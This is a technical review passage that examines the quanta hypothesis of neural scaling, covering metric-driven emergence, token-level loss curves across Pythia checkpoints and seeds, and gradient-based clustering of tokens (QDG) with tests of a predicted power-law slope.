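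Much of the original interest in jumps came from tests of whole tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which makes it impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps result from the researchers' choice of metric.

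They assume that loss per token falls smoothly as models get larger, so the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly too. If a test gives credit only for complete ten-token answers, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token (bits) | Chance that all ten are right | Average number wrong |
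|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the models in the first two rows would most likely get no answers correct, which makes the later rise look even more sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent gives curves much like the published ones.

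"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested its argument on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. Performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens one would have to change to correct them. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option.

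Counting wrong tokens also has problems, because the partial credit it gives may not measure arithmetic at all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but misses the sum by 7,000.

The argument is weaker against quanta than against emergent abilities in general. It shows that accuracy can jump without a jump in loss, but the abrupt curves in Pythia are curves of loss on single tokens. A smooth count of wrong digits doesn't exclude quanta either, because it averages over several digits and many sums. The parity networks also had a smooth average, even though they improved abruptly on every subtask.

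Some thresholds also remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their performance against average training loss instead of model size. On two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, one English and one Chinese, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. The probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold. This threshold marks where improvement began. It doesn't show that the models learned any one skill all at once, because performance rose gradually from there and each collection averages over many questions.

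### Multiple-choice questions and the weak quanta hypothesis

Multiple-choice questions raise a further difficulty, because a model can give the correct answer a higher probability without getting better at choosing it. Suppose a small model gives each of four options a probability of 1 percent, with the rest going to text that is not an answer. A larger model has learned what an answer looks like and gives each option 20 percent. The loss on the correct option falls from 6.6 to 2.3 bits, but both models are guessing. If a still larger model gives the correct option 60 percent and the other three 20 percent between them, the loss falls by a smaller amount, to 0.7 bits, even though only this model has learned the answer.

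Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect on individual questions in five model families, including Pythia. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they correlated the log-probability of the correct answer with training computation. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions, but for only 40 percent when they used the probability of the correct answer relative to the listed alternatives. Accuracy was even less closely correlated with computation.

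The high correlations are rank correlations, which reflect only whether the values rise in the right order, so the log-probabilities may not have risen smoothly. A single jump halfway along the range gives a rank correlation of about 0.75 even if the values on each side of it are in random order. The result shows that the loss on the correct answer improves fairly reliably with scale, but not whether it improves in steps.

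Xia and colleagues had seen the two kinds of progress occur separately in the OPT models. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden improvements, the perplexities of the correct and incorrect options at first fell together. They diverged only when the model's overall perplexity dropped below about 8, which was also when accuracy rose. Within a single model's training, however, accuracy on these tasks rose fairly smoothly, which Xia and colleagues took as support for the argument about metrics.

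In his January 2026 essay, Michaud answered that argument with multiple-choice results from Wei and colleagues. He argued that the probability of the correct option can rise smoothly while the model gets better much more suddenly at telling it apart from the wrong ones. This is a fair objection to measuring an ability by that probability. It doesn't establish that the improvement is discrete, because the most probable option can change abruptly when the gap between two options passes smoothly through zero. Testing whether the improvement is discrete would require plotting that gap for each question.

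In the same essay, Michaud retreated from the original conjecture to what he called a "weak quanta hypothesis". The claim most in need of weakening was that everything a model learns is discrete. If only some skills are discrete, smooth token curves no longer have to be explained by hidden steps, and one would expect a mixture of abrupt and smooth curves, as in Pythia. But a claim about some skills is hard to refute, because smooth curves don't count against it, however many there are, and one convincing example is enough to confirm it.

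A weaker claim of this kind also explains less. The derivation of the scaling law adds up quanta that are each either present or absent. If part of the fall in average loss comes from gradual improvement, that part needs a separate explanation for why it follows a power law. Since most of the Pythia tokens improved at several sizes, gradual improvement could account for most of the fall.

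## Loss on single tokens during training and across repeated runs

In Pythia, a token's loss curve can have 154 points when plotted against training steps, one per checkpoint, compared with seven when plotted against model size. The 154 points all come from one network, whereas each of the seven comes from a separate training run.

### Shapes of the training curves

During Pythia's training, the loss on some tokens drops sharply, on others it falls gradually, and on others it rises after the model has learned to predict them well. These rises, which also occur in the OPT models, are the hardest pattern to explain with the quanta hypothesis.

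Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, measured such rises in five models of 124 million parameters, each trained with a different seed. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. At each checkpoint they recorded the loss on a million tokens of text the models had not seen, then fitted a smooth curve to each token's losses over training. Their score for forgetting is the sum of the rises along that curve.

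Some of the early learning was trivial, because around step 1,000 the models' predictions mostly reflected how common each word is, whatever the context. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the four tokens before them but met the study's learning criterion unusually early. On 89 percent of these, the loss reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps and later rose by more than 2.5 bits. Loss on such tokens can rise even as the model improves, because a model that starts using context gives less probability to words that don't seem to fit, and occasionally one of those words is the correct one.

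Other rises in loss were temporary. Among 269 tokens with high forgetting scores but very low final losses, 92 percent had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits before the model recovered. One token with a high forgetting score is "lane" after the words "so fast", in a text about a software tool called fastlane. Copying from earlier in the text would lead the model to predict "lane", while ordinary usage would lead it to end the sentence. The loss may rise and fall as the model changes how much it relies on each, though this is only a guess.

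*Rho-1* (2024) describes a similar mixture of loss curves in a model with about a billion parameters that was further trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Of about 320,000 test tokens, 12 percent ended with a higher loss than they started with, and the loss on many others kept fluctuating. The switch to mathematical text may have caused some of the increases.

Wang and colleagues let their S-shaped curves either rise or fall when fitting them to losses against training steps. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text. As with model size, tokens differed mainly in when their loss changed. But an S-shaped curve can describe only one main change, so it can't fit a token whose loss falls, rises and falls again.

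### How noise can look like a jump

Naomi Saphra, who worked on PolyPythias, has raised a more basic objection. Loss curves on single tokens are noisy, so among millions of them, some will look like a plateau followed by a drop by chance, and a researcher who searches for that shape will find it.

In his January 2026 essay, Michaud checked this for jumps between model sizes. He selected tokens where the 70-million- and 160-million-parameter Pythia models had losses within 1 bit of each other and the 410-million-parameter model had a loss below 0.5 bits.

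Some tokens could pass this filter by luck. Suppose that the expected loss on a token falls steadily, from 5 bits to 3 to 1 at the three sizes, and that each run's actual loss varies around the expected loss with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The first two losses are then within 1 bit of each other about 8 percent of the time, and the third is below 0.5 bits about 16 percent of the time. Both happen on about 1.2 percent of tokens, so about 12,500 out of a million such tokens would appear to jump, although the expected loss falls steadily on all of them.

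Michaud then looked at the selected tokens in other seeds of the 160-million-parameter model. On many tokens, other seeds showed partial progress, so the apparent plateau was an accident of one run. But on some, the loss still dropped abruptly in every available seed.

Noise in the 160-million-parameter runs is unlikely to explain these remaining tokens, because every seed would have to be unlucky on the same token. Noise at the other two sizes could still produce a few. In the example above, with ten runs at the middle size but only one at each of the others, about 140 of the million tokens would pass the filter in all ten runs, mostly because the smallest model happened to do unusually well on them. Repeating the runs at all three sizes would remove nearly all of these tokens.

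Within a training run, each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so a chance deviation can last for many checkpoints, and slow random drift can look like a series of steps. Training again with another seed is a good check, since a drop with a systematic cause should recur.

### How similar repeated runs are

Repeated runs are very similar by one measure. Chang and colleagues found that a token's fitted curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93 percent of the other tokens' curves. Many sudden rises and drops also recurred. Since each run saw the text in a different order, Chang and colleagues argue that these changes must depend on the state the model has reached, not on particular training examples. This suggests that some abilities can be learned only after others, but steady hidden progress of the kind that Barak and colleagues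 found in parity networks would also make a drop occur at a similar time in every run.

The 99.93 percent figure is weaker evidence about timing than it seems. The distance between two curves depends on their height as well as on when they fall, and a token that is hard in one run is nearly always hard in the others (the correlation between final losses is 0.98). Learning times had a correlation of 0.84, but the criterion was lenient, because a token counted as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing, about 15.6 bits, to its lowest value. For a token that eventually reaches 2 bits, the halfway point is 8.8 bits. A model that predicts from word frequencies alone reaches that loss on any word that makes up more than about 1 in 450 tokens.

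Wang and colleagues also compared three seeds of their 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the loss on the same token fell at similar times and in similar ways. They base this on representative examples, so it is unclear how often the timing differs.

PolyPythias allows a broader comparison, across model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds chose the same answer to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models favoured the same wrong answers, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Average accuracy was much more consistent across seeds, so two models can be equally accurate overall while getting different questions right.

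Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers with sudden spikes in training loss and poor final accuracy. Studies that include them may overstate how much ordinary runs differ at that size.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models give to every possible next token. It used five PolyPythias seeds at each size, including the outlier seed 3, and 4,662 tokens of text. It measured differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss one model would have when predicting tokens drawn from another's probabilities. Models from different seeds grew more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned word frequencies, and then less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly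 became more similar again, but the smallest did not.

Each model's average loss fell throughout training, even while the predictions of runs with different seeds were diverging. If all runs learned the same quanta in the same order and at the same pace, their predictions should have stayed close together. The runs may have learned different things first, or learned the same things with different errors. On rare tokens, their predictions ended up less alike than they had been before training. This is less striking given that untrained models all spread their probability almost evenly and so agree with one another. But one would expect to find many of the rarer quanta on rare tokens, and the runs did not settle on the same predictions there.

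### Abilities that appear at different times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences in timing when they tested specific abilities. They gave single prompts to all ten PolyPythias seeds at each size. In one prompt, the model sees a string that ends in 9, then the same string without its last token, and has to predict the 9. In others, it has to continue a numbered list or work out which of two people received something. They counted an ability as present from the first checkpoint where the model's top choice was correct.

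All ten seeds succeeded on the repetition prompt at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Successful runs of the same size learned the task at widely different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed close to zero and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

Baherwani and colleagues treat this probability as a continuous measure that avoids all-or-nothing scoring, but early progress can still be hard to see in it. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is almost invisible on a plot of probability, yet it lowers the loss from 13.3 to 6.6 bits. The same curves might look much more gradual if plotted as loss.

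Baherwani and colleagues' experiments inside the models are better evidence that something real changed. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each position. For each prompt, they found the 16 heads that mattered most to the jump and copied those heads' attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which would be hard to explain if the jump were only noise. The experiments don't show how abruptly the patterns formed, because late checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

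The timing also varied between examples of the same task within one run. In the 410-million-parameter models that solved every example of the copying task, the sets of important heads for two examples overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the model may learn the copying procedure all at once but learn at different times to apply it to different examples. If so, even copying a string involves several quanta.

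These results are compatible with the similar curves that Chang and colleagues found. Most of their million tokens come from ordinary text, where common words and short phrases account for much of the early improvement. The prompts that Baherwani and colleagues used require particular attention patterns, which a model may learn early, late or never, depending on the run.

### Whether outcomes form separate clusters

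Training with many seeds can show whether runs fall into separate groups or are spread evenly between failure and success. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs generally grew gradually with size, so if only one run is trained at each of two sizes, a jump in performance could simply mean that the smaller model's run came from the failing group and the larger model's from the successful one.

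The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the groups. A similar split appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, then trained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored almost zero because they didn't answer in the required format. When the share was 10 percent, some copies scored near zero while others got at least 25 percent of the answers right, the level of guessing. When it was above 20 percent, all copies scored around the guessing level or higher.

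At 10 percent, the losses on the exam questions also formed clusters (p < 0.001 on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values departs from the nearest single-peaked distribution). The losses on the training text had only one peak, so the split was not visible in the average loss. But the copies shared most of their original weights, and the clusters differed largely in whether the copies had relearned the answer format. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how often models learn things this way when they train from scratch.

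Clusters don't always separate models that have a skill from models that lack it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first auxiliary to the front. On test sentences where only the first rule was right, most six-layer models scored 100 percent, and some scored zero because they had learned the other rule.

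A decisive test in natural text would need hundreds of seeds and a separate distribution of losses for each token. At a given training step, the losses on a monogenic token should cluster around two values, a lower one for runs that have learned the quantum and a higher one for runs that have not. As training continues, runs should move from the higher value to the lower one, while the two values stay the same. A token that depends on two quanta could have up to four such values. If learning is gradual and the runs keep roughly the same pace, the losses should instead form one cluster that moves down during training. The losses on a token with many small contributions would look much the same, so the test could identify quanta only on tokens that depend on a few of them. Two clusters would show that each run's transition is short compared with the differences in timing between runs, but the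 transition could still have intermediate stages.

Ten seeds are too few for this. If a tenth of all runs have learned a quantum by some step, a sample of ten runs has a 35 percent chance of including none of them, while a sample of 200 would include about 20. Saphra's objection also applies here, because a test with a threshold of p < 0.001 could flag up to 1,000 of a million tokens by chance. Researchers would have to select tokens using half of the runs and test them on the other half. They could also vary the starting weights and the order of the data separately, to see which determines the cluster a run ends up in. PolyPythias already includes a few runs of this kind at 160 million parameters, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used them to study the influence of training data.

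## Grouping tokens by gradient similarity

Loss curves show when a model gets better at predicting a token, but not which other tokens depend on the same skill. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues tried to sort tokens by skill without naming any skills in advance. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), groups tokens whose loss gradients point in similar directions.

### Why similar gradients might mean shared machinery

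If a weight plays no part in predicting a token, its entry in the gradient of the loss on that token is zero. Suppose a model uses one set of weights to continue numbered lists and another to close brackets. The gradients for two list tokens may then have large entries in the same places with the same signs, while the gradients for a list token and a bracket token hardly overlap. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat similar gradients as a sign that the model uses the same internal mechanism to predict both tokens. They call the measure crude. One reason is that a weight can be essential to a prediction and still have a gradient near zero, if changing it slightly makes little difference.

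Gradient similarity also has a more exact meaning, which doesn't involve mechanisms. If a small training step of size η follows the gradient g₁ of one token, the loss on a second token with gradient g₂ changes by about

−η (g₁ · g₂)

Two tokens therefore have similar gradients when a little training on one would also improve the prediction of the other. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that language models generalise because gradients shared by different examples lead to solutions that work for all of them. They use this idea to explain how circuits form. If they are right, gradient similarity while a skill is forming is a good clue to which tokens belong in the same group. But QDG measures gradient similarity only in a finished model, on tokens the model already predicts well. Tokens that had similar gradients early in training may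 no longer have similar gradients by then.

### The algorithm

QDG has five steps:

1. For each token, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's weights and write it as one long vector.
2. Divide the vector by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. For each pair of tokens i and j, take the dot product of these vectors. This is the cosine of the angle between them, Cᵢⱼ, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
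4. Convert the cosine to an angular similarity between 0 and 1, using Ĉᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(Cᵢⱼ)/π.
5. Choose a number of groups and apply spectral clustering to the table of similarities.

Spectral clustering treats the tokens as a network in which each similarity is the strength of a link, and looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Finding the best division would take far too long, so the method uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities to give each token a position in a space with relatively few dimensions. It then groups tokens that are close together.

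For example, suppose a model has only three weights. Token A is the next number in a list of songs, token B is the next number in a list of contract clauses, and token C is a closing bracket.

| Token | Gradient | Length | Gradient divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (0.60, 0.80, 0) |
| B | (8, 6, 0) | 10 | (0.80, 0.60, 0) |
| C | (0, 5, 12) | 13 | (0, 0.38, 0.92) |

The cosine is 0.96 for A and B, 0.31 for A and C, and 0.23 for B and C. The angles are about 16, 72 and 77 degrees, which gives angular similarities of 0.91, 0.60 and 0.57. Forming two groups means separating one token from the other two. Separating C cuts links with a total strength of 0.60 + 0.57 = 1.17, while separating A would cut 1.51 and separating B 1.48. So the list tokens, A and B, form one group, and the bracket, C, is on its own. B's gradient is twice as long as A's, but this has no effect after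 step 2.

Two gradients at right angles still have an angular similarity of 0.5. In a set of 10,000 tokens, a token in a group of 25 has 24 links within its group and 9,975 links outside it. Most of the outside links probably have a strength near 0.5. If they were all equally strong, they would favour no particular division, but small irregularities across thousands of weak links can outweigh a few strong ones, which makes small groups hard to find.

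### The experiment on Pythia

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on their smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, using 10,000 tokens from the test portion of the Pile. Computing the similarities for about 50 million pairs of tokens took a few hours on one GPU. They did not try larger Pythia models because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the size of each gradient grows with the model.

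They used only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability above 90 percent. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and they also suspected that tokens with very low loss were more likely to be monogenic. But even if every group is a quantum, the groups cover skills for easy text and leave out the hard tokens that account for most of the average loss.

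Michaud and colleagues used gradients from the attention and feed-forward layers. They left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, partly because these are very large and partly because their gradients may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation in between. They also left out the layers that rescale vectors (layer normalisation), whose gradients had seemed less informative in toy experiments.

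Another filter removed many tokens that the model could predict by copying. It dropped any token that completed a three-token sequence that had occurred earlier in the context. For example, if a text had already mentioned the "Bank of Finland" and the words "Bank of" came up again, the filter would drop the second "Finland". Such tokens were excluded because they are common and could have crowded out other skills, and because QDG had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. That trouble is a bad sign for the method, because copying is among the best understood mechanisms in language models, and a method that sorts tokens by mechanism should do well on it.

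### What the groups looked like

With 400 groups, the average group had 25 tokens. Michaud and colleagues found that many of the groups, though not all, showed some coherent behaviour. In the clearest example, every token continues a numbered list. According to a summary from IAIFI, their research institute, the lists include song titles, legal clauses and book chapters. The correct token differs between examples, so the group can't be just a collection of identical answers.

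Another group consists of newlines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict a line break when the line is nearly full, so it presumably keeps some track of the line's length. Gordon, Baker and colleagues later found a similar group using a different measurement (*Towards Spectroscopy*, 2026).

Most groups, however, involve predicting a single token. Michaud and colleagues read them and judged that the examples in a group usually had the same answer for the same reason. They did not report how many groups were coherent and how many were not. Gordon and colleagues point out that the publication did not include the full set of groups, so outside readers can't count the coherent ones from the published examples, which were presumably among the clearest.

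The hypothesis doesn't specify how many groups there should be, and Michaud and colleagues tried many values. They also used the sizes of the groups to test whether skill frequencies follow a power law.

They repeated the procedure on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories, again with 10,000 tokens and 400 groups. They used a looser filter that required only a loss below 1 bit, which means the model gave the correct token a probability above one half. Many groups reflected stock patterns in the stories. One group contained "time" after "Once upon a", another contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later", and a third contained quotation marks that open a line of speech.

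In a more interesting group, the model has to choose a noun that the story has already mentioned, such as "door" or "wagon". The task is the same even though the nouns differ, and it resembles the copying that QDG had trouble with on Pythia. The method can evidently group some tokens of this kind, at least in text with a small vocabulary and repetitive plots.

### Similarity that comes from the answer

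Two tokens with the same correct answer tend to have similar gradients even if the model predicts them in different ways. To score each possible next token k, a language model takes the dot product of its final internal vector h and an output vector uₖ. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to h is

−(1 − p) × (u − ū)

where p is the probability of the correct token, u is that token's output vector, and ū is the average output vector of the wrong tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* uses a similar division, into a component that raises the score of the correct token and one that lowers the scores of the others.

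Training computes the gradients of all earlier layers by working backwards from this vector. If two tokens have the same correct answer, u is the same for both, so the backward calculation starts from similar directions. Information about the answer therefore also passes into the gradients of the earlier layers, and leaving out the gradient of the output table doesn't solve the problem.

The answer is only part of the similarity. Suppose that a layer multiplies an input vector a by a matrix of weights, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If only one position in the text matters, the cosine between two tokens' gradients for that matrix is

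cos(δ₁, δ₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

A real transformer adds up many such terms over positions and layers, but the product shows that two tokens have similar gradients only when the layer receives similar inputs (a) for both and its output needs a similar correction (δ). If two tokens have the same answer but unrelated contexts, the cosines might be 0.8 for δ and 0.2 for a, which gives a product of 0.16. If the contexts are also alike, with a cosine of 0.8, the product rises to 0.64.

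This would explain why most groups have one answer and a recognisable reason for it. It also suggests that the groups may only reflect similarities in the text. Commas after phrases of time, for example, have the same answer and similar contexts, so a method that compared only the text might group them too.

The product may also explain QDG's trouble with copying. Two copied tokens can have unrelated contexts and unrelated answers, so their gradients may be nearly at right angles even if the same attention heads did the copying. Alternatively, copying may not be a single skill, as the results of Baherwani and colleagues suggest. QDG's failure on these tokens is consistent with both explanations.

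The numbered lists and the nouns in TinyStories are the best evidence that QDG finds more than shared answers. But even the lists are ambiguous evidence, because numerals appear in similar places in text and so probably have similar output vectors.

Michaud and colleagues also tried QDG on multitask sparse parity, where the right groups are known. All 500 subtasks have the same two possible answers, so a shared answer can't account for 500 groups. Examples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average than examples from different subtasks.

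But this test is easier than the one on language. The weights attached to a subtask's control bit have a nonzero gradient only when that bit is on. Michaud and colleagues used the gradients of all the weights in this test, so the gradients revealed which subtask each example came from. In the Pythia experiment, they left out the input table, which removed the closest equivalent of this information. A fairer check would leave out the control-bit weights and report how often examples are grouped with others from their own subtask.

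### From groups to quanta

Spectral clustering assigns every token to exactly one group. This makes sense only if the tokens are monogenic, meaning that predicting each one depends on a single skill, and Michaud and colleagues call that assumption likely unrealistic. A token that needs both grammar and physics could be grouped with tokens that need the same grammar, with tokens that need the same physics, or in a group that makes no sense. One remedy would be to express each gradient as a sum of a few directions that many tokens share, so that a token could draw on several skills.

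The method also returns 400 groups whenever a researcher asks for 400, even from random vectors, so the number of groups is no evidence about the number of skills. The important question is whether the groups are more coherent than expected by chance, but people easily see a pattern in 25 short extracts once they start looking for one. Raters who also saw groups from simpler methods, and did not know which groups came from QDG, would judge this more reliably.

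Even perfectly coherent groups would not show that a model learns skills all at once, because QDG uses only one model, taken at the end of training. A model that slowly improved at continuing lists over 100,000 steps could produce the same group as one that learned to do so in 100 steps. Coherent groups support dividing the model's behaviour into parts, but the hypothesis also requires each part to be either present or absent.

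Several control experiments would help, and the 2023 study contains none of them:

- **Grouping by text alone.** Researchers could group the same 10,000 tokens by the correct answer and the few tokens before it. If the result closely matched QDG's groups, the gradients would have added little.
- **An untrained model.** Any groups that QDG finds in Pythia's checkpoint from before training can't reflect skills, so they would show how much of the grouping comes from the text and the design of the network.
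- **Other seeds.** Real skills should produce much the same groups in each PolyPythias run of the same small model, apart from any that some runs never learn.
- **Timing.** The loss on the tokens in a group could be followed through all 154 checkpoints. If the group is a quantum, its tokens should improve together, and more closely together than tokens from other groups with the same answer and a similar final loss.
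- **Intervention.** If the tokens in a group depend on the same weights, disabling those weights should damage predictions across the group and largely spare other tokens with the same answer.

The timing test comes closest to testing the hypothesis directly. It needs the comparison tokens because QDG selects tokens with very low final loss. The loss on all of them must have fallen during training, and much of that fall may have happened in the same early period, regardless of which skills the tokens depend on.

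### Looking inside the groups

Researchers have since used QDG mainly to find behaviours for other methods to explain. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) uses it as the first stage of an automatic procedure that turns raw text into descriptions of how a model predicts thousands of groups of tokens. Michaud co-authored this study, so it is not an independent test.

They used the same small Pythia model but tried several alternatives to the gradient, including the model's activations (the values it computes on the way to a prediction) and estimates of how much each activation contributed to the prediction. They also raised the number of tokens for the gradient version to 100,000. Spectral clustering was impractical for the resulting 5 billion or so pairs, so they used k-means, a faster method that assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Before clustering,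 they used a random matrix to compress each gradient to 30,000 numbers, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Their filter for copying was stricter than the original. It removed a token if it had followed the same preceding token anywhere earlier in the context.

To study a group, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They estimated how much the loss on the group's tokens would change if each feature were set to zero, and kept the features with the largest effects. These features form a circuit for the group, which a person can inspect to see whether the group corresponds to a single mechanism.

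In two examples described in detail, a group of tokens did not correspond to a single mechanism. In one group, every token is the word "to" before a verb, which a person reading the extracts would probably have called one skill. The model predicts some of these tokens from a word that an infinitive can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and others from the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". The two kinds of prediction use partly separate features all the way to the last layer.

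The other group consists of numbers that continue a sequence, much like the best example from 2023. Its circuit includes general features that advance many different numbers and letters by one, and narrow features that respond to one particular number in a repeated pattern. For instance, when "Chapter" appears again after "Chapter 3", a narrow feature brings back the 3, and a general feature helps turn it into a 4. So the behaviour that looked most like a single quantum seems to have parts, some of which work for only one number. Similarly, the small model in the 2022 write-up learned ten separate rules for a task that looked like one skill.

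If these parts are the real quanta, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, then a QDG group contains several quanta, and its size doesn't measure the frequency of any one of them. The result also depends on the sparse autoencoders, which might split a single mechanism into several features. Marks and colleagues call evaluating such groups and circuits an important open problem.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of QDG on a language model. Related work by Gordon and colleagues instead groups tokens by how a model's attention heads respond to small changes in the data. They say this would be formally connected to grouping by gradients only under a simplifying assumption about the shape of the loss. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle to a replication, since the original similarity calculation needed only one GPU for a few hours.

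## Whether skill frequencies follow the predicted power law

The sizes of the QDG groups allow a numerical test of the hypothesis. If each group is one quantum, the loss exponent of 0.083 measured on Pythia implies that a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

### The slope of the group sizes

Michaud and colleagues plotted the size of each group against its rank. A slope of −1.08 on such a plot means that the group at rank 200 has 47 percent as many tokens as the group at rank 100.

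Some of the real curves sagged and then dropped steeply instead of staying straight, and the curves' shape depended on the chosen number of groups. Michaud and colleagues therefore plotted the curves for many different numbers of groups on the same axes and measured the slope of the envelope, the line along the outer edge of all the curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with −1.08.

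An error of 0.2 is small relative to the slope but large relative to the loss exponent, which under the theory equals the slope's magnitude minus 1. A slope of −1.24 implies a loss exponent of 0.24, almost three times the measured 0.083. With an error of 0.2, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the parameters would remove 3 percent of the reducible loss at the low end of that range and 26 percent at the high end.

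The groups in this range are also small. If 1,000 quanta with exactly the predicted frequencies shared 10,000 tokens, the most common would have about 1,700 tokens, the hundredth would have 12 and the thousandth would have one. The slope therefore depends mostly on groups of a dozen tokens or fewer, which are the hardest for spectral clustering to find.

### Checks against known frequencies

Michaud and colleagues checked the method on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the frequencies. They applied QDG to 10,000 examples that a trained network predicted almost perfectly. The true slope was −1.4, but the envelope had a slope of about −1.1. This error of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 they allow for, and it put the measured slope almost exactly at the value predicted for Pythia, although the true slope was clearly different. If the method had the same bias on language, the true slope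 for Pythia would be about −1.5, well away from the prediction. The bias could easily be different on language, where nobody has measured it.

They also simulated the clustering with 1,000 artificial skills whose sizes followed a power law. Each skill had a random centre in a space of up to 1,000 dimensions, and each token was a random vector scattered around its skill's centre, in place of a gradient. With 1,000 dimensions and noise twice as large as the spread of the centres, two tokens of the same skill have a cosine of only about 0.2. At this setting, the simulated curves had the same sag and cliff as the Pythia curves. Clustering can therefore bend a line that should be straight, so a bent curve is not evidence against power-law frequencies.

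Michaud and colleagues then varied the true exponent from 0.8 to 1.5. The slope of the envelope followed it with errors of around 0.2, and they based their uncertainty estimate on these errors. But they had chosen the noise and the number of dimensions to make the curves resemble Pythia's, and they assumed separate skills with power-law sizes in every simulation. They did not simulate skills with other size distributions or tokens that don't fall into groups, either of which might produce a similar envelope.

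### How much the match is worth

QDG may also have distorted the slope by grouping only tokens that the model already predicted almost perfectly. A model probably predicts tokens best when they depend on the most common skills, so a larger share of those skills' tokens would pass this filter, making the slope steeper. The exponent of 0.083, by contrast, depends mostly on the hard tokens that the filter removes.

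The predicted slope is uncertain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that a fit which leaves out the irreducible loss can give less than half the true exponent. Michaud and colleagues don't mention allowing for irreducible loss in their Pythia fit, and studies of other language models that do allow for it find parameter exponents near 0.35, which would predict a slope of about −1.35. The measured slope of −1.24 is within 0.2 of both this prediction and Michaud and colleagues' own, and only slightly further from the slope of about −1 that sorting tokens by the word to be predicted would give. The match therefore adds very little support for the hypothesis.

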